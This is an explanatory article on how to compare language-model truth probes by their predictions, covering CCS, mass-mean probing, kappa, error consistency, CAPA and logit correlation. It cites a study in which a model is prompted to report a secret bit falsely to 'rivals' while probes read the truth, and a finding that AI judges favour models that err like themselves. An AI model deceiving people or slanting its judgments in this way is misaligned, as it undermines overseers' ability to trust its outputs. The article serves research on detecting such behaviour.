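# Do two truth probes make the same predictions? Agreement on and off the training distribution

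## What is a truth probe, and why compare two of them by their predictions?

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts, from the internal activity of a language model, whether a statement is true. Researchers build truth probes because a model's output does not reliably reflect the information inside the model. For example, a model that learned to imitate human writing may repeat a common misconception. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed looking for the right answer in the internal activity instead. But one model usually yields many probes that score about the same on the available statements, and those probes may disagree on other statements.

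### From a sentence to a verdict

A language model splits a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, each list has 8,192 numbers. A researcher picks a layer and a token position and uses the activations there as a vector x that represents the whole sentence.

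Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose the position by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with a false statement placing Chicago in Canada. Then they swapped in single activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far each swap pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE". Swaps at the end of the statement and its closing punctuation had a large effect, so they took x from the full stop, at layer 15. Burns and colleagues instead mostly used the last token in the last layer, while Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, averaged over the tokens of the model's response at layer 33. When two probes take their input from different layers, comparing their weights means little, but their predictions on a sentence can still be compared.

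A linear probe consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each entry of x, and a single number b, the bias. It computes

z = w · x + b,

that is, it multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. The result z is the logit. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit into a number between 0 and 1, and the verdict is "true" if that number exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above zero. Since w is itself a vector in the space of activations, it also marks a direction there, the truth direction.

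Suppose, for example, that activations had only two entries, the Paris sentence gave x = (2, 1), and probe A had weights (1.5, −0.5) and bias −0.5. The logit is then 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, the sigmoid gives 0.88, and the verdict is "true". If "The city of Paris is in Japan" gave (−1, 1), the logit would be −2.5 and the verdict would be "false".

### Four ways to find the weights

Logistic regression needs statements labeled true or false. It adjusts w and b until the sigmoid outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. Marks and Tegmark point out that if another feature varies in the data and its direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts w away from that feature's direction. The probe then separates the true and false training statements well, but w no longer points along the truth direction.

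Their alternative, mass-mean probing, uses labels but no optimisation. It sets w to the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones. When the test statements are of the same kind as the training statements, they also multiply w by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix to correct for overlapping features. The corrected method is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, and it finds the same direction as logistic regression if both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance.

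Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, works without labels. It starts from contrast pairs, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France". After subtracting the average activation of each half, so that the word "not" alone does not separate them, it looks for weights that give the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with a small value of

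(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the second term, confidence, penalises that. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while with both at 0.5 it is 0.25. CCS's final prediction is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example.

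The fourth method applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the same pairs. It subtracts one half of each pair from the other and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, the top principal component. The sign of each difference along this direction sorts the pairs into two groups. The reasoning is that the two halves differ almost only in whether they are true, so truth should account for most of the variation.

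Many of the statements in this literature come from datasets that Marks and Tegmark built from fixed templates:

| Dataset | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| cities | The city of [city] is in [country]. | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. (true) |
| neg_cities | The city of [city] is not in [country]. | The city of Paris is not in France. (false) |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'. | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. (false) |
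| larger_than | x is larger than y. | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (false) |

The datasets are designed to limit shortcuts. Each city appears in one true and one false statement, and the false countries follow the same frequencies as the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than one ending in another country. But truth still correlates with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement, at 0.85 in cities and 0.95 in sp_en_trans. In neg_cities the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", and it makes the statement false. A probe that detects probable text could therefore pass as a truth probe on cities, and a researcher who tested it only there couldn't tell the difference.

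### Scores and signs

Accuracy is the share of statements for which a probe's classification matches the label. It depends heavily on the bias b: a probe with an excellent direction but a bad bias may classify everything as true and get only half of a balanced dataset right. AUROC is popular because it avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement receives a higher logit than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements have logits 3 and 1, and two false ones have logits 2 and −1. The true statement has the higher logit in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75, and accuracy happens to be 75% as well. Adding 10 to every logit lowers accuracy to 50% but leaves AUROC unchanged. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and an AUROC of 0 means that every false statement has a higher logit than every true one.

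Neither score compares one probe with another. Two probes with 90% accuracy might make identical mistakes and agree on everything, or make entirely separate mistakes and disagree on a fifth of the statements. (How much agreement two unrelated probes would show anyway is a further problem, and needs a correction for chance.)

Neither CCS nor PCA determines which side of the boundary is "true". Swapping the two probabilities in the CCS example, to 0.2 and 0.9, leaves the loss at 0.05, and a principal component is just as good after multiplication by −1. Someone therefore has to choose the sign, a step that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) call truth-disambiguation in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Burns and colleagues kept whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on each test set. Roger (2023) observed in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*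 that this extracts one bit from the test labels and lets even an untrained random probe score above 50%.

Choosing a probe's sign separately for each test set can inflate its score, and when we compare probes it also hides inversions. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements counted as lies. On ordinary true and false statements, its AUROC was about 0.28. Flipping the sign for that test set would have raised the AUROC to 0.72, making a probe that ranks statements mostly backwards look mediocre but usable. The same flip turns 10% agreement between two probes into 90%. The sign should therefore be set once, on a reference set such as cities, and stay fixed for every later comparison.

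Burns and colleagues also sketch a way to set the sign without labels. The method uses "and" to join two statements that fall on opposite sides of the boundary. One of them must be false, so the joint statement is false, and the side it lands on is the "false" side. This works only if the model handles "and" correctly.

### Where the candidates come from

Changing the method, training set or layer produces a new candidate probe. For CCS, changing the random starting weights can be enough. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes/no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, has a probe with the lowest possible CCS loss. They set p⁺ to 1 where the feature is present and 0 where it is absent, and p⁻ to the opposite. The two always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

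The theorem doesn't establish whether a linear probe can express such a feature or whether training would find it, so they tested this too. They took film reviews, added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and trained 50 probes per method on the activations of Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on the actual sentiment of the reviews dropped to chance. PCA picked up the added word instead. A substantial number of the CCS probes separated banana from shed perfectly and others did not, although only their starting weights differed. Real data doesn't look like this, but in a milder version, where the prompt described the views of a character called Alice, nearly half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions it affected. EleutherAI, an open research group, also reports large variation in CCS across runs, datasets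 and models. The method remains in use. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) build on it in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, though they call its stability under rephrasing unclear.

To find other candidate directions, Roger ran CCS twenty times, requiring each new direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, it fell from 92% to 91% when the first direction was removed. He concluded that there are at least twenty good candidates for the model's "beliefs". Yet when he reran CCS on one dataset with ten different seeds, he judged the directions to be roughly the same, reasoning that a cosine similarity of 0.4 is already large in a space of 1,024 dimensions. It is hard to tell from that number alone whether two probes are the same.

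### Why the weights do not settle it

Researchers usually compare probes by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. As the Paris example shows, this can be high for probes that make different predictions and low for probes that make the same ones.

Let probe B have weights (1.5, 4) and bias −5. B is nearly orthogonal to A (their cosine is about 0.04), but its logits match A's on both sentences: 2 for "The city of Paris is in France" (3 + 4 − 5) and −2.5 for the Japan sentence. The second activation equals 1 in both sentences, so B's large weight on it only adds a constant, which the bias offsets. If that activation is 1 in every affirmative sentence, the two probes give the same logit on all of them.

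Now suppose the second coordinate is −1 whenever a sentence contains "not". "The city of Paris is not in France" becomes (2, −1). Probe A gives 3, "true", and probe B gives −6, "false". B is right about this sentence, but both probes would wrongly classify "The city of Paris is not in Japan" as false. Real probes also disagree on negated statements, for reasons that need a separate discussion.

Two probes can also have very similar weights and make opposite predictions. For example, weights of (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a cosine similarity above 0.99, but with zero bias and an activation of (2, −50), the first gives a logit of 2 and the second gives −3. A small difference in weights has a large effect on the logits if it lies along a direction in which the activations vary a lot.

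Redundancy has a similar effect. If a model stored the same information in twenty separate activations, twenty probes could each copy a different one, and they would all be orthogonal but give the same verdicts. So the twenty directions that Roger found could be twenty different features or one feature stored many times. Accuracy and angles cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the probes' answers have to be compared statement by statement.

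In real models, activations vary mostly along relatively few directions. Ying and colleagues put the effective dimensionality of their data below 100, out of 8,192, which leaves thousands of dimensions where two probes' weights can differ with almost no effect on their predictions on that data. A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), measured how well a probe's AUROC on a new dataset can be predicted from its cosine with a second probe trained on that dataset. The fit (R², where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.06 to 0.72 across models, layers and topics. Weighting the cosine by how the new data vary raised R² above 0.93 in every case. This weighted cosine is closely related to the correlation between the two probes' logits.

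A probe's weights still matter when it is used to change a model's behaviour, because two probes with similar accuracy can have very different effects. Marks and Tegmark found that logistic regression and mass-mean probes had very similar accuracy on sp_en_trans. They then added each probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements, to see whether the model would treat them as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model is as confident as it is for a true statement. For probes trained on the cities dataset, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the mass-mean direction scored 0.77.

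### Equivalent on which inputs?

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of similarity between whole neural networks. Two networks are functionally similar when they give similar outputs for the same inputs, and representationally similar when their internal activations are alike. Two truth probes often share the activations of a single model, so comparing them internally mostly means comparing their weights. Functional similarity applies to probes without modification, and we can measure it by giving both probes the same statements and comparing their logits or verdicts.

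Klabunde and colleagues warn that high functional similarity on one set of inputs does not imply similarity in general, since those inputs may have been easy to classify and unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify differences. Two linear probes with weights w and w′ and biases b and b′ give identical logits on a set of statements if and only if (w − w′) · x = b′ − b for the activation x of every statement in the set. Their weights can therefore differ only in directions along which those activations do not vary. Identical verdicts require only that the two logits fall on the same side of zero for each statement.

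Behavioural equivalence is therefore always relative to a stated range of inputs. Probes A and B are equivalent on affirmative sentences about cities but not on all sentences about cities, so the claim that "the two probes agree" has no definite meaning until we specify the statements.

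## How much agreement is more than chance?

The agreement rate is the share of statements that two probes classify the same way. Computing it requires neither labels nor access to the weights, but it is hard to interpret because two accurate probes agree on most statements even if their errors are unrelated.

Take two new probes, A and B, and 1,000 statements, half of them true. A gets 950 right, B gets 940 right, and both are wrong on 20:

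| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| A wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Each probe can give only two verdicts, so two probes agree on a statement whenever both are right or both are wrong. A and B therefore agree on 910 + 20 = 930 statements, an agreement rate of 93%.

If B's errors were independent of A's, both probes would be right with probability 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893 and both wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003, so they would agree on 89.6% of the statements by chance. The real pair agrees on only 34 more statements per thousand. Chance agreement rises with accuracy: it is 58% for two probes with 70% accuracy, while *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) gives 90.5% for two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time. An agreement rate of 91% would therefore be far above chance for the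 weaker pair but barely above it for the stronger one.

### One formula, two baselines

Chance-corrected agreement takes the agreement above the chance level and divides it by the most that was possible above that level:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below chance. The formula doesn't specify what "expected" means, and *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* (Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson, 2026) stresses that the choice of chance model changes what the result measures. Two choices matter most for truth probes.

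Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for human raters, calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each category. If A outputs "true" for a fraction a of the statements and B for a fraction b, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). If both output "true" half the time, the expected agreement is 0.5, and an observed agreement of 0.93 gives a kappa of (0.93 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.86.

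Error consistency instead bases its chance level on the two accuracies. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* to test whether image-recognition networks and people fail on the same pictures. The expected agreement for A and B is the 89.6% from above, so their error consistency is (0.93 − 0.896)/(1 − 0.896) = 0.034/0.104 ≈ 0.33.

The observed agreement is 93% in both calculations, and only the baseline differs. Cohen's kappa compares A and B with two probes whose verdicts are unrelated. Any two probes that both detect truth will agree far more often than that. A and B would have a kappa of 0.79 even if their errors were independent. Error consistency compares them with two probes that have the same accuracies but unrelated errors. A high kappa therefore means that one probe could replace the other on these statements, and a high error consistency means that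 they fail on the same ones. A and B are close to interchangeable here, but most of their errors are not shared.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive reading, in which one classifier copies some of the other's responses. We'd see a kappa of 0.86 if B copied A's verdict on 86% of the statements and tossed a fair coin for the rest. For error consistency, B instead copies whether A is right or wrong on some statements, and is right at a fixed rate on the others. If the two accuracies were equal, the share of statements copied would equal the error consistency. Here the accuracies differ slightly, so the share is 36% if B copies A and 30% if A copies B.

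High accuracy does not guarantee high error consistency. Athreya and Malladi compared 45 vision models with ten people at recognising objects from silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the people's consistency with one another. Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. Their example is quicksort and mergesort, which work differently but always return the same sorted list.

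### What error consistency needs

Cohen's kappa needs only the verdicts, so a researcher can compute it on unlabelled text. Error consistency needs true labels and is very sensitive to mistakes in them. Suppose the 20 statements that A and B both "got wrong" were actually mislabelled. After correction, A has 30 errors and B has 40, with none in common. The verdicts haven't changed, so the agreement rate is still 93% and kappa is still 0.86. But the accuracies are now 97% and 96%, the expected agreement is 93.2%, and error consistency drops from 0.33 to about −0.04, which means that wrong labels on 2% of the dataset had created all of the apparent similarity.

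Error consistency is also informative only when both probes make some errors. If both are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero. If exactly one is perfect, Klein and colleagues prove that error consistency is 0 whatever the other's accuracy. This is a problem for truth probes, which often come close to perfect accuracy on their training data.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that two probes can both score perfectly on one set of trials and very differently on another. The system prompt gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit (0 or 1) and told the model to report it truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. Jayabahu trained two probes on ally trials to read the bit from the activations, one with the same system prompt as the test trials and one with a different prompt. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so they agreed on all of them and had no errors to compare.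 On the same rival trials, their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986. AUROC doesn't directly measure agreement, but one probe ranked the rival trials almost backwards and the other almost perfectly.

Error consistency can be positive even for probes that mostly disagree. Suppose one probe is 80% accurate on a new topic and the other, which is inverted there, is 20% accurate. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the statements. If they agree on 40%, the most these accuracies allow, their error consistency is 0.12, yet they still disagree on 60% of the statements. Reports of error consistency should therefore always include the agreement rate.

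### When nearly every verdict is "true"

If a poorly set bias term makes two probes output "true" for almost every statement, they will agree on most statements by chance. Suppose each outputs "true" for 95% of statements and they agree on 92%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

Kappa is only 0.16 because the probes rarely agree on which statements are false. Both output "true" for 910 statements and "false" for 10, and they disagree on the remaining 80. Each probe output "false" for 50 statements, but only 10 of those were the same. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes separate measures of agreement for "true" and "false" outputs. Positive agreement is 2 × 910/(2 × 910 + 80), or 96%, and negative agreement is 2 × 10/(2 × 10 + 80),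 or 20%. These are more informative than kappa alone, since two probes that each output "true" for half the statements and agreed on 58% of them would also have a kappa of 0.16.

If both probes output "true" for every statement, they agree 100% of the time and kappa is again zero divided by zero. Lippitt and colleagues follow the convention of recording this as 0. A kappa of 0 in a results table may therefore mean that the probes' verdicts were unrelated or that both probes gave every statement the same label.

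The two probes may also have different biases. Suppose that A outputs "true" for 90% of the statements and B for 50%, and that every statement B accepts is one that A accepts too. This is what would happen if the two probes had the same truth direction and B simply had a stricter threshold. They agree on 60% of the statements, and three measures that Lippitt and colleagues discuss give very different pictures of this pair:

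| Measure | Convention | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | keeps the two "true" rates separate | 0.20 |
| Scott's pi | pools them into one average rate | 0.05 |
| Kappa divided by its maximum | counts the most agreement that the two rates allow as perfect | 1.00 |

The 0.20 is the relevant value for swapping one probe for the other, because the swap would change 40% of the verdicts. The 1.00 is an important clue that both probes may track the same feature, because it shows that the disagreement could be entirely due to the thresholds. It isn't proof, because verdicts can nest in this way even when the probes rank the statements differently.

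### Adding confidence: CAPA

Verdicts leave out how confident a probe is. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for "true" produce opposite verdicts, while 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same one. Klabunde and colleagues call verdicts hard predictions and the scores or probabilities behind them soft predictions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) built Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a version of error consistency for soft predictions. They used it to compare language models on multiple-choice questions and found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

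CAPA uses the same formula but computes the observed and expected agreement from the probes' probabilities. If probes A and B assign a statement probabilities p and r of being true, their agreement on it is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), the chance that they would agree if each verdict were drawn independently with those probabilities. The observed agreement is the average of this value over all statements. For the expected agreement, CAPA replaces each probe's accuracy in the error-consistency formula with the average probability that the probe assigns to the correct verdict.

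Goel and colleagues give an example with two items, which we can read as a true statement followed by a false one. Probe A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 of being true, and probe B gives 0.7 and 0.6. Both probes call both statements true, so both are right on the first and wrong on the second, and their error consistency is 1. CAPA computes agreement from the probabilities, which gives 0.66 on the first statement and 0.56 on the second, for an average of 0.61. A gives the correct verdict an average probability of (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, and B also averages 0.55, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.505. CAPA is therefore (0.61 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or 0.21.

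CAPA has a second advantage on multiple-choice questions. Error consistency treats two models as agreeing if both are wrong, even when they chose different wrong answers, whereas CAPA counts that as a disagreement. This advantage disappears for true/false verdicts, which have only one wrong answer. Goel and colleagues show that CAPA without probabilities is then identical to error consistency, so CAPA's only remaining advantage for truth probes is that it uses their confidence.

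CAPA's use of probabilities also has a drawback, because the score depends on how extreme they are. Goel and colleagues note that CAPA never quite reaches 1, but it can fall far short. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate and always gives its own verdict a probability of 0.8. If we compare it with an exact copy, the observed agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The average probability of the correct verdict is 0.74, which makes the expected agreement 0.615, so CAPA is only 0.17. Multiplying the probe's weights and bias by a large number leaves every verdict the same, but moves the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and CAPA towards 1.

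Logistic regression fits the scale of the weights to the labels, but mass-mean probing does not, so the probabilities from the two methods may not be comparable. CAPA values are hard to interpret unless both probes are first calibrated, so that statements given a probability of 0.8 are true about 80% of the time. Even after calibration, the CAPA value for a probe and its own copy is a better maximum to compare against than 1.

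### How precise are these numbers?

All of these measures come from a sample of statements, and another sample would give different values. The usual way to estimate this variation is the bootstrap. We draw 1,000 statements at random from the original 1,000 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keep both probes' predictions for each statement together. We compute the measure on this new sample, repeat the process a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Athreya and Malladi recompute both the observed and the expected agreement in every draw, since both are estimates.

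For A and B, standard large-sample formulas give nearly the same answer as a bootstrap would. If the 1,000 statements are independent, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 93% | 91.4% to 94.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.86 | 0.83 to 0.89 |
| Error consistency | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |

Error consistency is by far the least precise, because it depends on few errors. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials, with accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%. When they added confidence intervals to a well-known comparison of 52 image models with people, the overall gap between models and people remained, but every model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it.

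They also provide a test of whether error consistency differs from zero. It simulates many pairs of independent classifiers with accuracies close to the observed ones and counts how often their error consistency is at least as far from zero as the observed value. The test would easily find a difference for A and B, since their errors coincide on 20 statements and independent errors would coincide on about 3. But this would show only that their errors are related, and A and B still disagree on 70 statements.

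The statements in truth-probe datasets are rarely independent. "The city of Paris is in France", its negation and its French translation all depend on the same fact, so two probes that disagree on one are more likely to disagree on the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of such dependence in MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points for a model's score. Treating the ten versions of each problem as one cluster gave 1.62 points, 1.88 times as large. The 2,500 questions were therefore about as informative as 700 independent ones.

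The solution is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples facts instead of sentences, so a draw that includes a statement also includes its negation and all its translations. In the cities dataset, all the sentences about a city stay together. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the sentences within each fact. In Anglin's simulations with about three texts per person, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only about 92% of the time. The cluster and hierarchical bootstraps both came close to 95% after a small correction, though the hierarchical one was a little too cautious. But with 30 texts per person and 20 people, the cluster bootstrap reached only 91.7% and the hierarchical one 94.7%. A fact with one negation and a few translations is closer to the first case, so the cluster bootstrap is a reasonable default.

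The small correction matters when agreement is nearly complete. If two probes agree on all 100 statements, every resample also shows 100% agreement, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Anglin suggests adding one artificial success and one artificial failure, here an agreement and a disagreement, before resampling. For clustered data, these two form an extra cluster. For 100 independent statements, the Wilson interval formula is another option and gives 96.3% to 100%.

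### Which measure to report

The agreement rate and Cohen's kappa are the right measures for a claim that one probe can replace another. On unlabelled text, they and soft versions of kappa are the only options. When one verdict is much more common than the other, positive and negative agreement should also be reported. Error consistency is better for a claim that two probes share their mistakes, if the labels are reliable, both probes make a fair number of errors and their accuracies are similar. CAPA is worth adding only for calibrated probes. The correlation between logits is a more natural way to compare confidence because it doesn't depend on the logits' scale.

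Off the training distribution, some measures of agreement can fall while another stays the same. Suppose that A and B both drop to 75% accuracy on a new topic, still output "true" half the time, and agree on 75% of the statements. The agreement rate has fallen from 93% to 75% and kappa from 0.86 to 0.50. But with these accuracies the expected agreement is 62.5%, so error consistency is still 0.33. The probes are much worse substitutes for each other than before, but the overlap in their errors, relative to what their accuracies predict, has not changed. To test whether a measure differs between the two datasets, the bootstrap should resample each dataset and compute the difference in every draw, because the two confidence intervals can overlap even when the values differ.

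Goel and colleagues urge researchers to release predictions for individual items as well as overall scores. For two truth probes, that means a file with each statement, its label and the logit from each probe. Anyone can use this file to compute every measure described here.

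## What does the correlation of two probes' logits add?

Verdicts discard a probe's ranking of the statements as well as its confidence, since logits of 0.1 and 6 both become "true".

The logit correlation, r, is the Pearson correlation of two probes' logits over a stated set of statements. To compute it, we subtract each probe's mean logit, multiply the two remainders for each statement and average the products. Dividing this average, the covariance, by the two standard deviations gives a number between −1 and 1. Here are the logits of three new probes on four statements:

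| Probe | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | r with A | Agreement with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | | |
| B | 1 | 4 | −4 | −1 | 0.47 | 100% |
| C | 2 | −1 | −3 | −6 | 1 | 75% |

B makes the same predictions as A but is most confident where A is least confident. If we raised both thresholds to 2, they would disagree on statements 1 and 2. C's logits are A's minus 2, so C ranks the statements in the same order as A and disagrees on statement 2 only because its bias is different.

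As C shows, r does not depend on the bias. It also does not depend on the scale of the weights, so it doesn't need the calibration that CAPA requires. But it cannot replace the agreement rate, because two probes with r = 1 may still make many opposite predictions. Flipping one probe's sign flips the sign of r, so the signs must be fixed before computing r. A few extreme logits can also dominate r, so Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks, is a useful check.

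### The same weights on different data

If both probes are linear and read the same activations x, we can also compute r from their weights w and v. The biases are constants, so they drop out of the covariance. With two activations, the covariance of the logits is

w₁v₁ Var(x₁) + w₂v₂ Var(x₂) + (w₁v₂ + w₂v₁) Cov(x₁, x₂).

With thousands of activations there are many more terms of the same kind. If Σ is the matrix that holds every variance and covariance of the activations, the sum is wᵀΣv. Each probe's own variance has the same form, so

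r = wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) √(vᵀΣv)).

If all activations had the same variance and were uncorrelated, this correlation would be the ordinary cosine of the two weight vectors. Ying and colleagues call the weighted version the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. The name can mislead because the better-known Mahalanobis distance between data points uses the inverse of Σ. They explain in a follow-up that the cosine uses Σ itself because it compares weights instead of points.

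The weights stay the same when a probe meets new statements, but Σ changes, and r changes with it. Suppose one probe has weights (1, 3) and another has (1, −3), and that the two activations are uncorrelated. The plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite. Their logit correlation depends on the data:

| Variance of first activation | Variance of second activation | Calculation | r |
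|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1 − 9)/(1 + 9) | −0.8 |
| 100 | 0.01 | (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09) | 0.998 |
| 1 | 100 | (1 − 900)/(1 + 900) | −0.998 |

In the second row, the first activation typically moves both logits by about 10, while the second moves them by about 0.3 in opposite directions, so a researcher with only these statements would find the probes interchangeable. In the third row, the second activation moves the logits by about 30 in opposite directions and the first moves them by only 1, so the two probes' logits are almost perfectly negatively correlated.

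Plain cosine can therefore make similar probes look different. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten logistic regression probes to detect toxic responses in Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google. The training differed only in that each probe had its own 500 examples from the same source. The cosines between pairs of probes averaged 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33. Wehner and Fritz conclude that the decision boundaries differ substantially and that the probes are less likely to share failures.

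But the cosines compare only the weights, so the probes could still make nearly identical predictions. Suppose a quarter of each weight vector's squared length lies along a direction that all ten share, and the rest is noise from the particular training examples, orthogonal for every pair. The cosines are then 0.25. If the activations' variance is 100 times as large along the shared direction as along the noise directions, and variation along these directions is uncorrelated, r is 25/(25 + 0.75), or 0.97. Wehner and Fritz standardised each activation to a variance of 1, but correlated activations still vary much more along some directions than others.

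### From correlation to agreement

For one kind of data, r determines the agreement rate. If the two probes' logits are jointly normal (each is bell-shaped, and so is every weighted sum of the two) and both have a mean of zero, the probes give the same verdict with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. UBC's *Some hints for Problem 4, Assignment 4*, a handout from a statistics course at the University of British Columbia, outlines the proof. It rescales both variables to a variance of 1 and writes the second as a mixture of the first and an independent normal variable. The pairs of independent values form a round cloud, and each probe's threshold is a straight line through its centre. The probes disagree in two opposite wedges between the lines, and each wedge has an angle of arccos(r). Together they take up arccos(r)/π of the circle, and the rest is the agreement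 rate.

The same expression appears in the study of time series. Finch's *Number of Sign Changes* (2019) cites a 1945 proof by Rice that a series of n values with mean zero and correlation ρ between neighbours changes sign (n − 1) arccos(ρ)/π times on average. A sign change between neighbours corresponds to a disagreement between probes.

| r | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
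| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.998 | 98% |

A correlation of 0.9 sounds high, but on data like this the probes would give opposite verdicts on about one statement in seven.

A good truth probe's logits usually form two clusters, one for true statements and one for false ones, so the formula does not fit them well. Suppose that half the statements are true and that, for both probes, the true statements have a mean logit of 3 and the false ones −3, with normal scatter of standard deviation 1 around each mean. Suppose also that the two probes' scatter is independent. Each probe's variance is then 9 + 1 = 10 and the covariance is 9, so r is 0.9 and the formula predicts 86% agreement. But each probe is wrong on only 0.13% of the statements, and the two agree on 99.7%. The formula's prediction is too low because it assumes that logits are most common around zero, where a good truth probe has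 few. The agreement rate should therefore be calculated directly from the probes' verdicts.

### Correlation within true and within false statements

In this example, the two sets of logits share only their dependence on whether a statement is true. Within the true statements alone, or the false ones alone, r would be 0. The overall correlation of 0.9 shows that both probes separate true from false, which we already knew from their accuracies.

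The covariance splits into these two parts. When half the statements are true, Ying and colleagues use a standard result that the total covariance matrix equals the average covariance within the two classes plus a quarter of δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. For two probes' logits, this means

total covariance = average covariance within the classes + ¼ × (gap of A) × (gap of B),

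where a probe's gap is its mean logit on true statements minus its mean logit on false ones. In the example both gaps are 6, so the second part is 9. If the correlation within each class were −1, the overall r would still be (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and if it were 1, the overall r would be 1. Everything that could distinguish these two probes beyond their gaps is squeezed into the range from 0.8 to 1.

Overall r also depends on the fraction p of statements that are true, because p(1 − p) replaces the quarter. The same two probes would have an r of 0.76 on a dataset with 10% true statements and 0.26 on one with 1%. A drop in r off the training distribution may therefore reflect only a different balance of true and false statements. The correlations within each class do not depend on this balance.

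Reports of r should therefore include separate correlations for the true statements and the false ones. Averaging the two can hide a difference between them, since 0.6 and −0.6 average to zero. These correlations need labels, as error consistency does, but they are still informative when neither probe makes a mistake. Comparing the logits of Jayabahu's two probes within each class might have revealed a difference on the ally trials.

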